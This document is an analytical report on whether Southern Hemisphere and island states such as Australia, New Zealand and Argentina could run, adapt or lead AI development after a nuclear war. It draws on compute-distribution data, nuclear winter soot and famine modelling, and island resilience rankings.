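# Southern Hemisphere and Island States as AI Developers After a Nuclear War

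## Why a nuclear war could change who leads AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Both countries have nuclear weapons and would probably be targets in a large nuclear war. Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America are far from the likely targets, and climate researchers expect the cold that could follow such a war to hurt them less than the Northern Hemisphere. These places have little AI industry. A war could therefore ruin the countries that lead in AI while sparing some that have never come close to leading. Far more people have studied whether the survivors could feed themselves than whether they could keep AI systems running, build new ones or even take the lead.

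### Where AI is made

Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% everywhere else, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data. The Chinese share is less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), so most of those countries rely on infrastructure that the United States and China control.

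AI depends on AI chips, which are processors built for its calculations. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them in factories called fabs. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Two South Korean firms and an American one make most of the fast memory used in these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest patterns onto the silicon. All of these places are in the Northern Hemisphere. The United States is a nuclear power, South Korea and the Netherlands are its allies, and a war might be fought over Taiwan.

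Some of the countries that lead in AI are also likely targets in a nuclear war. *Averting AI Armageddon*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes a nuclear order that now has three main rivals (the United States, Russia and China) instead of two. Two of the three, the United States and China, also lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sets out several ways a race for advanced AI could itself make war more likely, for instance by speeding up military automation and leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

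Most countries have very little computing power for AI. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries by the AI chips that the biggest cloud companies rent out from data centres there. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to developing AI. "Compute South" countries have chips more useful for running it, which in practice means some older ones, according to Time. "Compute Deserts" have none for hire. The same team found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, The Decoder reported, with almost none in Africa or South America. American companies ran 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

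The 2024 census covers only computing that customers can rent, so it misses private and government machines. It can also classify a country as Compute North when the country has far too few chips to train a leading model.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter means years of cold and dim sunlight after soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. There is no rain there to wash the soot out, so it stays up for a long time and winds carry it around the world. Boyd and Wilson, who study islands as places to survive a catastrophe, group nuclear winter with very large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. In all three, particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight, temperatures drop and harvests shrink.

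Researchers measure the soot from a nuclear war in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Because the soot causes the cooling, its mass is a better predictor of the climate after a war than the number of warheads. Researchers disagree about how much soot a given war would produce, and the severity of the winter depends on that amount.

The cold would be milder in the south, because most of the fires would burn in the north, and on coasts and islands, because oceans lose heat slowly. A southern state might also be a non-belligerent, meaning that it takes no part in the war and nobody strikes it. This is less likely for a country that hosts foreign bases, and perhaps for one that hosts foreign data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

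Data centres could fail after a nuclear war if their staff ran short of food, or if trade collapsed and imported fuel, parts and chips stopped arriving. The cold itself would not harm a data centre. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, can also damage grids and electronics far from any burning city.

### Training a model and running one

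A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers called model weights. To train a model, developers feed it a huge amount of data and adjust the weights slightly at each step, using thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it, although serving millions of people takes a great deal.

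According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips. Its hardware cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The performance of such machines had been doubling every nine months, so the 2025 version of Colossus is already a low estimate of the computing power needed for a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time.

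Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a copy on a disk in Wellington or São Paulo would still work after the developer's headquarters was destroyed. The developers of most of the best models keep the weights private, and customers use the models over the internet. A hospital in Auckland that depends on an American model of this kind would lose access as soon as the undersea cable or the data centre at the other end failed.

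Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate what a country's companies own from what happens on its territory. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese-based companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither ownership nor location gives a government control by itself. After a war, location would matter more relative to ownership. A company's claim to machines on another continent is of little use when nobody can reach them, while a government with a foreign company's data centre on its territory would at least have the building, though it might lack the passwords, the spare parts or the people who know how the data centre works.

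Measuring AI capacity after a nuclear war requires a stricter measure than a count of chips. Usable compute means AI chips that still work and have the power, cooling, network and staff to run.

### Four levels of AI capacity

"Leading AI development" can mean very different things, and most of the disagreement about what a surviving state could do goes away once these meanings are distinguished.

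1. Running existing models. This takes the weights, the software and some usable compute.
2. Adapting them. Engineers take a finished model and train it further on a smaller body of data, or build tools around it, so that it can help with (say) local crops in a colder climate.
3. Training new frontier models. This takes a very large number of chips in one place, or in a few places with fast links, and people who have done it before.
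4. Making the chips. This takes fabs and everything that feeds them, including the memory and the lithography machines.

Other schemes divide the subject similarly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' north and south correspond roughly to the third level and the first, respectively. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses Singh and Sengupta's four pillars of data, compute, models and norms, in which the models pillar covers development, adaptation and deployment. Neither scheme has a separate level for chip-making, which is reasonable in peacetime because nearly every country, including the United States, buys its chips from abroad.

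People usually say a country leads in AI if it is at the front of the third level. After a war, though, a country without the fourth level would keep that position only until its chips wore out. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from an AI policy think tank, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A country with no fab and no supplier could increase its training compute only through longer runs.

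### Ahead of whom, and how soon

After a nuclear war, a state can keep a good deal of AI capacity and still not lead, or lead with much less than today's leaders have if everyone else has lost more. Assessing a country's prospects therefore requires asking which levels of AI capacity it could reach and who else could reach them.

A rough calculation suggests that a southern state could still trail the United States after a war that destroyed nine-tenths of American AI computing. The remaining tenth would be about 7% of the present world total. All the countries outside the United States and China together have about 18%, which the Southern Hemisphere shares with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. The surviving American chips might have no electricity, or no government able to use them. But to lead, a southern state would need the great powers to have lost nearly all their computing,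 or to be unable to use what remained.

The lead could also change over time, and a country that is ahead in the second year after the war could easily be behind by the twentieth. In the first year, a government has the chips, files and engineers it had on the day of the war. It has to keep the grid up and decide whether to give computing electricity and skilled people during a food emergency. Over the following decades, that starting stock matters less, and the lead depends more on whether anybody can make new chips, whether universities still train engineers, and whether trade comes back. The damaged powers might also recover in that time.

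### Where the refuge idea came from

The idea that some places could preserve civilisation through a catastrophe is older than the current AI industry and began with small shelters. In this literature, a refuge is a place where people, and perhaps industry and institutions, would survive. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) asked what a refuge needs for its inhabitants to rebuild afterwards, and stressed isolation and self-sufficiency. Their ideal was "surface-independence", meaning a refuge underground or in space, cut off from both the disaster and dangerous survivors. They therefore worked on basic problems, such as making food by chemical synthesis and getting rid of waste heat.

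Nick Beckstead doubted that refuges were worth the money. He argued in 2015 that most catastrophes would be either too small for a refuge to matter or too large for it to help. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), replied that even a one percent better chance of survival deserves attention, and looked for refuges among places that already exist. Much of their article concerns very remote islands. They put the ideal population at between 100 and 1,000 people, and one of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a scientific station of about 45.

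The article's shorter passage on large islands is the part useful for AI. Turchin and Green worry that survivors on the continents would live by looting, since scavenging is easier than making things, and would lose the skills needed to rebuild. A large island with universities, an educated population, natural resources and a military could avoid this and become a centre of reconstruction, and eventually the main centre of power. They name New Zealand, Hawaii, Taiwan, Japan and Iceland as possible examples. Hawaii and Taiwan are odd choices for a nuclear war, because Hawaii has many American bases and the war could be fought over Taiwan.

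They are more specific about New Zealand. They think it could possibly support, on its own, at least mid-20th-century technology, which they describe as "without an advanced computer industry". They offer no calculation, so this is only a judgement. It also covers only what New Zealand could make, and not how long the computers already there would last. Still, it would be a low starting point for a country trying to lead AI.

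In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, with New Zealand close behind and Iceland third. The others, including Japan, scored well below these three. Boyd and Wilson called the analysis an initial demonstration and left how best to weight the domains to further research.

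A ranking for pandemics applies only partly to nuclear war. Distance helps in both, but an island that closes its border against a disease still has normal sunlight and probably has trading partners that will recover. Boyd and Wilson later studied nuclear winter itself and suggested that New Zealand and Australia might worry less about special foods for a sunless world than about transport, energy, manufacturing and industrial inputs once trade has stopped. These industrial needs are much closer to those of an AI industry.

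The philosopher Toby Ord made the optimistic case in *The Precipice* (2020). He found it hard to see why New Zealand or south-eastern Australia would not come through a nuclear winter "with most of their technology (and institutions) intact". A reply from the same year, *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, accepts that the country would probably escape attack and extreme crop losses, but lists other ways it could collapse: the sudden end of global trade, perhaps more than a billion people trying to get in, attacks by panicking governments, and upheaval at home. The writer describes these as quick thoughts, but they point to a weakness in Ord's case, because a national AI programme would depend on institutions, and their survival is less certain than the country's geographic advantages.

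### Two subjects that seldom meet

Most research on AI and nuclear weapons examines how AI could affect war, such as whether it could trigger a launch, undermine command systems or upset deterrence. AI forecasters sometimes consider how a war could affect AI, but they focus on timing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which estimates when AI might match people across most work, puts the chance of a nuclear war between great powers at 10% and the chance that such a war would delay the technology past 2043 at 70%, for a combined 7% chance of delay. The estimate does not cover who would be building AI after the delay.

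The refuge literature has the opposite gap. It deals at length with food, energy and isolation, and hardly at all with data centres.

No published study appears to model which countries could run, train or supply AI after a nuclear war, so any answer has to be pieced together from research done for other purposes. The closest modelling is probably an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection, which traces chips through the American and Chinese economies to estimate the effects of a shock to Taiwan's supply. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. But it models only a supply shock, with both economies otherwise intact and no cities destroyed.

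## Food and climate in the Southern Hemisphere after a nuclear war

A southern state's plans for AI would depend first on its harvests, because no government would keep its engineers in data centres while the country starved. The main study of food after a nuclear war predicts severe shortages nearly everywhere. Its forecast for Australia is much better, but is based on weak evidence.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

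When a nuclear weapon explodes over a city, its heat can ignite material kilometres away, and its blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot air that carries the smoke upwards.

Modellers estimate the soot by multiplying several rough numbers. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia, in a region of about 30 million people. They assume about 11 tonnes of burnable material per person, count only the 70% of people who live in towns, turn 4% of the burned fuel into soot, and subtract a fifth for soot that never escapes the fire. If everything burned, that would make 4.7 to 10 Tg. They then assume that the bombs ignite between 30% and 70% of the fuel, which lowers the range to 1.4 to 7.1 Tg, and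 they settle on 5 Tg. The ignition assumption looks the weakest, because their fallout calculation spaces 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs evenly over some 600,000 square kilometres, and bombs spread out like that would miss most of the towns.

Sunlight can lift soot into the stratosphere even if the fires alone do not. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises and carries the soot with it. Satellite observations showed smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rising this way high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. Those fires confirm the mechanism, but they sent up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, at least 250 times less than in the smallest war that most modellers study.

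Once the soot has spread, less sunlight reaches the ground. In one widely used climate model, average temperatures over the world's present cropland fall by up to 1.5°C after 5 Tg of soot and up to 14.8°C after 150 Tg. The cold peaks within a year or two and takes more than ten years to pass. Rainfall also drops, especially where farmers rely on a summer monsoon. Crops grow slowly in the cold and dim light, and some never ripen.

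### Why the south would cool less

Most of the Southern Hemisphere is ocean, which probably protects it more than its distance from the fires does. All nine nuclear-armed states are in the north, but the soot would spread so widely that the south would get only slightly less. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions might cope with global catastrophes, lists large islands as good places to be, partly because the sea moderates their climate.

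The Southern Hemisphere would cool less than the Northern, but the cooling could still be substantial. A severe nuclear winter could make New Zealand up to 5°C colder, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of what the country might plant. A fall of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and grain in Southland, further south, might not ripen fully.

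The tropical rain belt tends to shift towards the warmer hemisphere, so a war that cools the north more should push it south. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* finds this shift in its simulations of the Ukraine–Russia war, in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year and parts of Russia by 5°C. Plants grow less across most of North America, Europe and northern Asia, and more in parts of the Amazon basin, Central Africa and Southeast Asia. This is mildly good news for Brazil, but extra rainforest growth is not the same as larger harvests, and the simulated war produces only 5 Tg of soot, which is small compared with other scenarios in the literature.

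### Six wars and their famines

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) calculated how much food nearly every country would have after six different nuclear wars. The researchers ran a climate model for each war and fed its temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model, which simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on today's fields. They fed sea temperatures and plankton growth into a separate fisheries model. They assumed that other crops would fall by the same percentage as the four simulated ones, and that livestock output would follow the supply of grass and feed.

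| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly (millions) | Without food by the end of year 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

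World production of crop calories falls by about 7% over the first five years after the smallest war, which would be the largest drop since UN records began in 1961. With 47 Tg of soot the fall reaches about 50%, and with 150 Tg it reaches about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fall less, but people get too few of their calories from the sea for this to help much.

The figure of 5.3 billion depends on strong assumptions. The calculation assumes that stored food runs out in the first year, that all international trade in food stops, and that each country then feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day, the least that would keep an underweight person alive and working, while everyone else gets nothing. The population data are from 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in total. Xia and colleagues do not subtract the people whom the bombs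 would already have killed, and they assume that farmers never switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. These choices make the famine look worse. But the crop model leaves out killing frosts, lost pollinators, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the actual famine worse. It is hard to say which set of omissions has the larger effect.

An end to trade would be a disaster for Japan or Egypt, but it would help the southern exporters. If trade continued as before after a 150 Tg war and farmers kept their animals, 20.9 million of Argentina's 40.4 million people would have no food, because so much of what was left would be shipped abroad. If exports stopped, the number would be 1.2 million. The southern advantage in these tables therefore depends partly on southern governments being willing and able to stop exporting food to hungry countries.

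### Australia, New Zealand and South America

The supplement to the study gives results for each country. The percentages below cover the four crops and sea fish in the second year after the war. The last two columns show how many people would have no food at 150 Tg with trade stopped, first if farmers keep their animals as normal and then if half the grain now fed to animals goes to people.

| Country | Population in 2010 (millions) | Output at 27 Tg | Output at 150 Tg | Without food, animals kept (millions) | Without food, half of feed grain eaten (millions) |
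|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 22.4 | +7.4% | +24.2% | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 4.4 | −14.3% | −60.9% | 0 | 1.1 |
| Argentina | 40.4 | −7.5% | −73.9% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Uruguay | 3.4 | −3.0% | −62.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Paraguay | 6.5 | −4.0% | −77.2% | 1.6 | 0 |
| Brazil | 195.2 | −12.6% | −67.1% | 77.2 | 40.4 |
| Chile | 17.2 | +4.4% | −63.7% | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| United States | 312.2 | −67.0% | −99.7% | 305.9 | 307.4 |
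| China | 1,367.4 | −64.2% | −98.6% | 1,360.5 | 1,361.3 |

Australia's farm output rises in a war that nearly wipes out farming in the north. On the study's map of the severe wars, Australia stays green while much of the world turns red.

The reason is wheat, which supplies almost half of the calories Australians eat when trade stops. The country grows far less rice, maize or soybean. Much of Australia is warm for wheat, so the crop benefits from a colder climate in the model. But the model simulates only spring wheat. Xia and colleagues assume that winter wheat changes by the same amount, and they warn that this may understate the damage, because winter wheat would face colder weather while it grows. The model also leaves out water shortages on irrigated fields, which is optimistic for Australia.

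The results across the six wars are also a little odd. Australian output falls by 7.7% at 5 Tg and by 20.7% at 16 Tg, then rises by 7.4% at 27 Tg and by 36% at 47 Tg. Perhaps more cold starts to help beyond some point. But Xia and colleagues ran the climate model only once for each war above 5 Tg, so some of the variation could be due to the weather in a single simulated year. They ran the smallest war three times and got nearly identical results, but they compared world totals, which would hide a good or bad season in one country.

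An earlier version of the same research, from 2021, seems to have projected a fall of about 27% in Australian output at 150 Tg, judging from figures that other researchers took from it. The published version projects a 24% rise. Australia can feed itself in both versions, but the discrepancy is another reason to doubt that a nuclear winter would be good for Australian farming, and that claim probably deserves no weight.

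Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, called the study useful but told Scientific American that modellers still need to better simulate how the world's crops are grown, pointing to the study's use of national production figures. Xia and colleagues accept that a single number for a country the size of Australia can hide large regional differences. The most severe war they model also includes no attacks on southern states. A strike on Australia, which hosts American intelligence facilities, or a large arrival of refugees would change the country's position in ways that no wheat model captures.

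New Zealand differs because it relies on grass-fed livestock. If farmers keep their herds, nobody in New Zealand lacks food in any of the six wars. If they slaughter the herds in the first year, 3 million of the 4.4 million people have no food at 150 Tg, and even the smallest war leaves a million without. The table's figure of 1.1 million people without food when people eat half of the feed grain is probably too high, because the formula for that case halves all livestock output along with the feed grain, including output from cattle and sheep that don't need the grain. A New Zealand government would want to protect its pastures and dairy herd before almost any other part of its farming.

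Most South American countries would lose between about 60% and 85% of their crop production at 150 Tg of soot. Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay could still feed themselves, or nearly, because they normally grow several times what they eat.

Brazil has a smaller food margin per person and many more people. If it kept livestock as normal, 77 million Brazilians would have no food. Giving people half of the feed grain would cut this to about 40 million, and ending household waste as well would cut it to zero. Brazil could therefore in principle avoid a famine in the worst war in the study, but only if rationing and grain policy worked almost perfectly within about a year. Chile, Peru and Colombia would face severe food shortages whatever they did with their livestock. Colombia would be unable to feed about 37 million of its 46 million people.

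### Boyd and Wilson's food threshold

Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, applied these percentages to islands. They took an estimate of the food energy each country produced per person in 2013, reduced it by the percentage for each war, and checked whether at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained.

At 150 Tg of soot, only five of the 38 island nations meet the food threshold: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia's food supply falls from 12,938 to 9,483 kilocalories per person per day, which is 4.3 times the threshold and enough to feed another 85 million people. New Zealand's falls from 9,569 to 4,000, which is 1.8 times the threshold and enough to feed about 4 million more. Indonesia falls just short of the threshold, at 1,854.

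These figures come from a preprint, and Boyd and Wilson changed some of them before publishing the paper in *Risk Analysis*, though they kept their conclusions. The preprint figures also use the 2021 version of the crop results. With the percentages that Xia and colleagues finally published, the same calculation gives New Zealand about 3,740 kilocalories, or 1.7 times the threshold, and Australia about 16,070, or 7.3 times. New Zealand's result barely changes, while Australia's rises from 4.3 times the threshold, which was already a very large surplus.

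New Zealand's figure is also weak because it is based on crops and fish, while most of the country's food energy comes from milk. In *Estimating Food Security after Nuclear Winter*, Wilson, Prickett and Boyd looked at exports instead and found that New Zealand normally exports about 3.9 times as much food energy as its people eat. Using the same approach, Boyd and Wilson estimate that a severe nuclear winter would cut this to about 1.65 times, with dairy products alone covering 142% of what people need. The food normally exported would therefore still be more than enough to feed the country. But this estimate also applies a fall of nearly 60%, taken from crops, to milk, and grass might do better or worse than crops.

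The test measures what farms could grow if they kept running. Boyd and Wilson assume that farmers still have fuel and that food is shared fairly, but they doubt that New Zealand could rely on having fuel.

### How much soot a war would make

All of this depends on the amount of soot, and researchers' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The larger estimates come mostly from university groups, especially at Rutgers and the University of Colorado, whose members also worked on the 2022 famine study. The main challenge to these estimates has come from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. A team at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. The university groups objected that the team had simulated a fire in a suburb with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. In 2020, researchers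 at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel a city holds per square metre, which partly supports both sides.

Some estimates fall in between. Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 Tg of soot, a fifth of the usual worst case, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 Tg.

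*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025, is an independent review by the National Academies that the US Congress requested. The committee saw classified work on emissions from fires, but it did no modelling of its own and did not link any war to a particular climate outcome. It mainly concludes that uncertainty grows at every step from the detonation to the effect on harvests. Nobody has good data on what modern cities contain that would burn, how much of it would turn into soot, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Plume height may be the most important unknown, because it determines whether the soot reaches the stratosphere.

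The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. It thinks a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and it wants scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Its largest war has fewer than half of the 4,400 weapons behind the 150 Tg figure. Scaling the soot down in proportion would give about 68 Tg, and less if many of the warheads hit missile silos in open country. Such scaling is unreliable, however, because the choice of cities can matter more than the number of bombs. In the famine study, 500 weapons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce 47 Tg, nearly three times as much soot per weapon as in the 150 Tg war.

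Research since then has not covered the middle of the range. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses 5 Tg and 150 Tg again, with an updated simulation only for the smaller war. It estimates the extra skin cancer deaths that damage to the ozone layer from a nuclear war would cause in the United States, China and Russia. An obvious next step would be to make the same estimate for Australia and New Zealand, which already have the highest skin cancer rates in the world.

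A United Nations panel may narrow the dispute. The General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, with 21 members and a report due in 2027. It was still at work in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. The panel can compare the rival fire models but can't test them with a full-scale city fire, so a wide range of estimates will probably remain.

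### What a milder winter would change

If the war produced about 30 Tg of soot, the closest of the six war scenarios would be the one with 27 Tg. Losses in that scenario are still much larger in the Northern Hemisphere than in the Southern. Output from crops and fish falls by about two-thirds in the United States and China and by 84% in Russia, compared with 7.5% in Argentina, about 13% in Brazil and about 14% in New Zealand.

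But a country can lose part of its harvest and still feed its people if they eat grain grown for animals. American farmers grow a lot of this grain, and Xia and colleagues find that if people ate half of it, the United States could feed everyone at 27 Tg of soot. France and Germany could also feed everyone, but China could not, and about 758 million people there would have no food. The number of Americans without food rises to 107 million at 37 Tg and 203 million at 47 Tg. The United States therefore stops being able to feed itself somewhere between 27 and 37 Tg, a range that includes the 30 Tg estimate for a war with Russia.

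This matters a good deal for who would lead in AI. If the soot is on the low side, American data centres might lose their power, their staff or their government to the bombs, but not to famine. A southern state would then be counting on the direct damage to put it ahead. If the soot is on the high side, hunger alone might finish off an American AI industry that had survived the attack. (These calculations cover only the effects of soot. A United States with ruined railways and ports might fail to move its grain even in a mild winter.)

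With 5 Tg of soot, the southern advantage in food almost disappears. Australia and New Zealand each lose about 8% and the United States and China about 14%, and all four could feed their people if they used some of their feed grain as food. If the war were between India and Pakistan, the United States and China, which lead in AI, would also have escaped bombing, so there would be little reason for the lead to move south.

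A mild nuclear winter would still be good for the southern countries themselves. By Boyd and Wilson's measure, New Zealand would have 3.6 times the food it needs with 27 Tg of soot, twice the margin of the worst case. The New Zealand study of frost-resistant crops includes a scenario in which war causes no nuclear winter, because the modelling is so uncertain. Farms would then have normal weather but would still need diesel, all of which reaches New Zealand by sea.

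## Studies that compare how well countries would hold up

A country with enough food can still lose its industry, for example if its power stations fail for lack of parts. Researchers who compare countries therefore try to judge whether a society would keep working, as well as whether its people would live. Boyd and Wilson distinguish between surviving a nuclear winter, thriving through one, and being able to restart industrial civilisation in the rest of the world.

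*No Place to Hide?*, which Florian Jehn and seven co-authors published in August 2026, defines resilience as a society's capacity to maintain critical functions and human welfare through a severe disruption. This includes withstanding the first shock, restoring what failed, and reorganising where the old ways no longer work. The definition allows a society to be measured against either what it had before the disaster or the minimum that people need to survive. The choice matters for AI because a country that lost every data centre but fed everyone would do poorly by the first standard and well by the second.

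### Thirteen indicators for eight islands

Boyd and Wilson's food test left five of 38 island states standing in the worst nuclear winter. Three more (Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines) passed in the mildest one, and Boyd and Wilson compared all eight. From earlier research on refuges and nuclear war they drew up 13 factors that might help a society keep its institutions and technology:

- food and energy self-sufficiency
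- communication, infrastructure and manufacturing
- access to trading partners
- social cohesion, social capital and political stability
- defence, education, health security and population

They found a published statistic for every factor except access to trade, which they judged themselves. Then they ranked the islands on each factor and averaged the ranks. Australia came first and New Zealand second, with Iceland close behind. The table shows the overall result for six of the eight islands and the three indicators that matter most for AI. The figures again come from the preprint.

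| Country | Energy self-sufficiency | Manufactured exports (China = 1) | Adults who completed upper secondary school | Average rank on all 13 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 320% | 0.042 | 80.0% | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 76% | 0.0079 | 75.1% | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 88% | 0.00057 | 74.1% | 2.8 |
| Indonesia | 184% | 0.052 | 38.1% | 4.4 |
| Mauritius | 16% | 0.0007 | 43.6% | 4.7 |
| Philippines | 49% | 0.025 | 30.5% | 5.8 |

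Australia also has the second-best health security score in the world and about three times the defence budget of any other island in the group. Iceland scores higher than Australia on infrastructure, internet use and all the measures of how well people get along. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which are not in the table, would have plenty of food but lack the infrastructure and manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade.

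### Problems with averaging the ranks

Ranks don't show how far apart countries are. New Zealand ranks one place above Iceland on education because of a gap of one percentage point, and two places above it on manufacturing, where its score is 14 times as high. The manufacturing gap matters more for a country that has to make its own spare parts.

The average also gives all 13 factors the same weight, though some overlap. Social cohesion, social capital and political stability all measure something like social order, which therefore counts about three times as much as energy or manufacturing. Food counts twice, as the entry test and again as a factor.

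Ranking only the six countries in the table by the average of its three indicators keeps Australia first but moves Indonesia up to second, ahead of New Zealand and then Iceland. This ranking isn't better, because Indonesia narrowly fails the food test in the worst case and its political stability score is below zero, while New Zealand's is among the best in the group. But it shows that New Zealand's second place is more sensitive to the choice of method than Australia's first place.

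The indicators are only rough measures of a country's ability to develop AI. Boyd and Wilson measure communication by the share of people who use the internet, which is 99% in Iceland and 87% in Australia. This doesn't show how many AI chips a country has, and many of those users are connecting to servers abroad. The manufacturing score tracks exports, so a factory that assembles foreign components can raise it, even though the factory would stop if the components no longer arrived. The energy figure combines electricity and liquid fuel, so New Zealand's 76% is a poor guide to whether it could power a data centre. The country imports all its refined fuel but generates much of its electricity from its own rivers and geothermal fields.

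A country's school completion rate doesn't show whether it has enough chip, network and power engineers for an AI programme. Iceland's rate is nearly as high as Australia's, but Australia has about 70 times as many people.

The social scores describe countries at peace with their trade intact. Wilson thinks the end of trade could gradually bring social collapse in New Zealand despite its high cohesion score, and he warned of "a false security for New Zealand" in The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023). In a statement from the University of Otago (2023), Boyd said that the country could preserve an industrial society, but that this was "not 'plug-and-play'" and would take years of planning. In their closer study of New Zealand, Wilson and Boyd even consider a slide back to 18th-century farming. New Zealand's second place in this ranking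 means that six other islands look worse, but it could still lose nearly all its technology.

### A review of 152 documents

Jehn and his co-authors took a broader approach by reviewing the literature on which places would cope best. They searched an academic database in October 2024 and found 3,200 documents. They narrowed these to 551, then 147, and finally 75 that met their criteria on a full reading. Specialists in subjects such as volcanoes, cyberattacks and societal collapse added another 77, for a total of 152.

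The review covers three classes of hazard. The first is a sudden loss of sunlight, as in a nuclear winter. The second is the loss of infrastructure over a continent or more, which a HEMP, a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack could cause by taking down electricity grids. The third is biological, mainly pandemics. A nuclear war could easily cause the first two together, and a pandemic could follow among weakened survivors. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a clear case for any one country is even harder to make when disasters overlap like this.

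Some factors recur across all three classes. Societies seem to cope better if they are democratic, wealthy, fairly equal, remote and decentralised, have a large industrial base and do not rely heavily on trade. Jehn and colleagues particularly stress government, because a state that cannot organise a response will waste its other advantages. Much of the recent evidence for this comes from Covid-19, when countries with less corruption and more effective governments had fewer deaths. This is evidence of how governments perform under strain, but trade continued during the pandemic and the power stayed on.

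For nuclear winter, the review adds a southern location and distance from nuclear-armed states and their alliances to the factors that would help a country hold up. It also reports that frost could reach deep enough to damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N, a danger the food studies do not cover. That would affect nearly all of the United States, Europe and Japan, and most of China.

Studies name Australia as resilient more often than any other country. Australia, New Zealand and Japan are the only countries with some evidence in their favour for all three classes of hazard, and Australia is the only one that earlier studies directly name in all three. For the loss of sunlight, the next best fits are Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. For the loss of infrastructure, Jehn and colleagues suggest Switzerland and Uruguay alongside Australia and New Zealand. No earlier study names Switzerland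 or Uruguay for this hazard, but Jehn and colleagues inferred that they would do well because both have stable democracies and plenty of hydropower.

Jehn and colleagues refuse to combine all this into one ranking. A combined score would need weights, and they see no evidence that could settle whether low inequality matters more than domestic fertiliser production, or whether being an island matters more than having a capable state. They also think some of these choices depend on values, which a technical analysis cannot settle. They prefer separate indices for each hazard, and perhaps for prevention, immediate response and recovery, with weights that readers could change.

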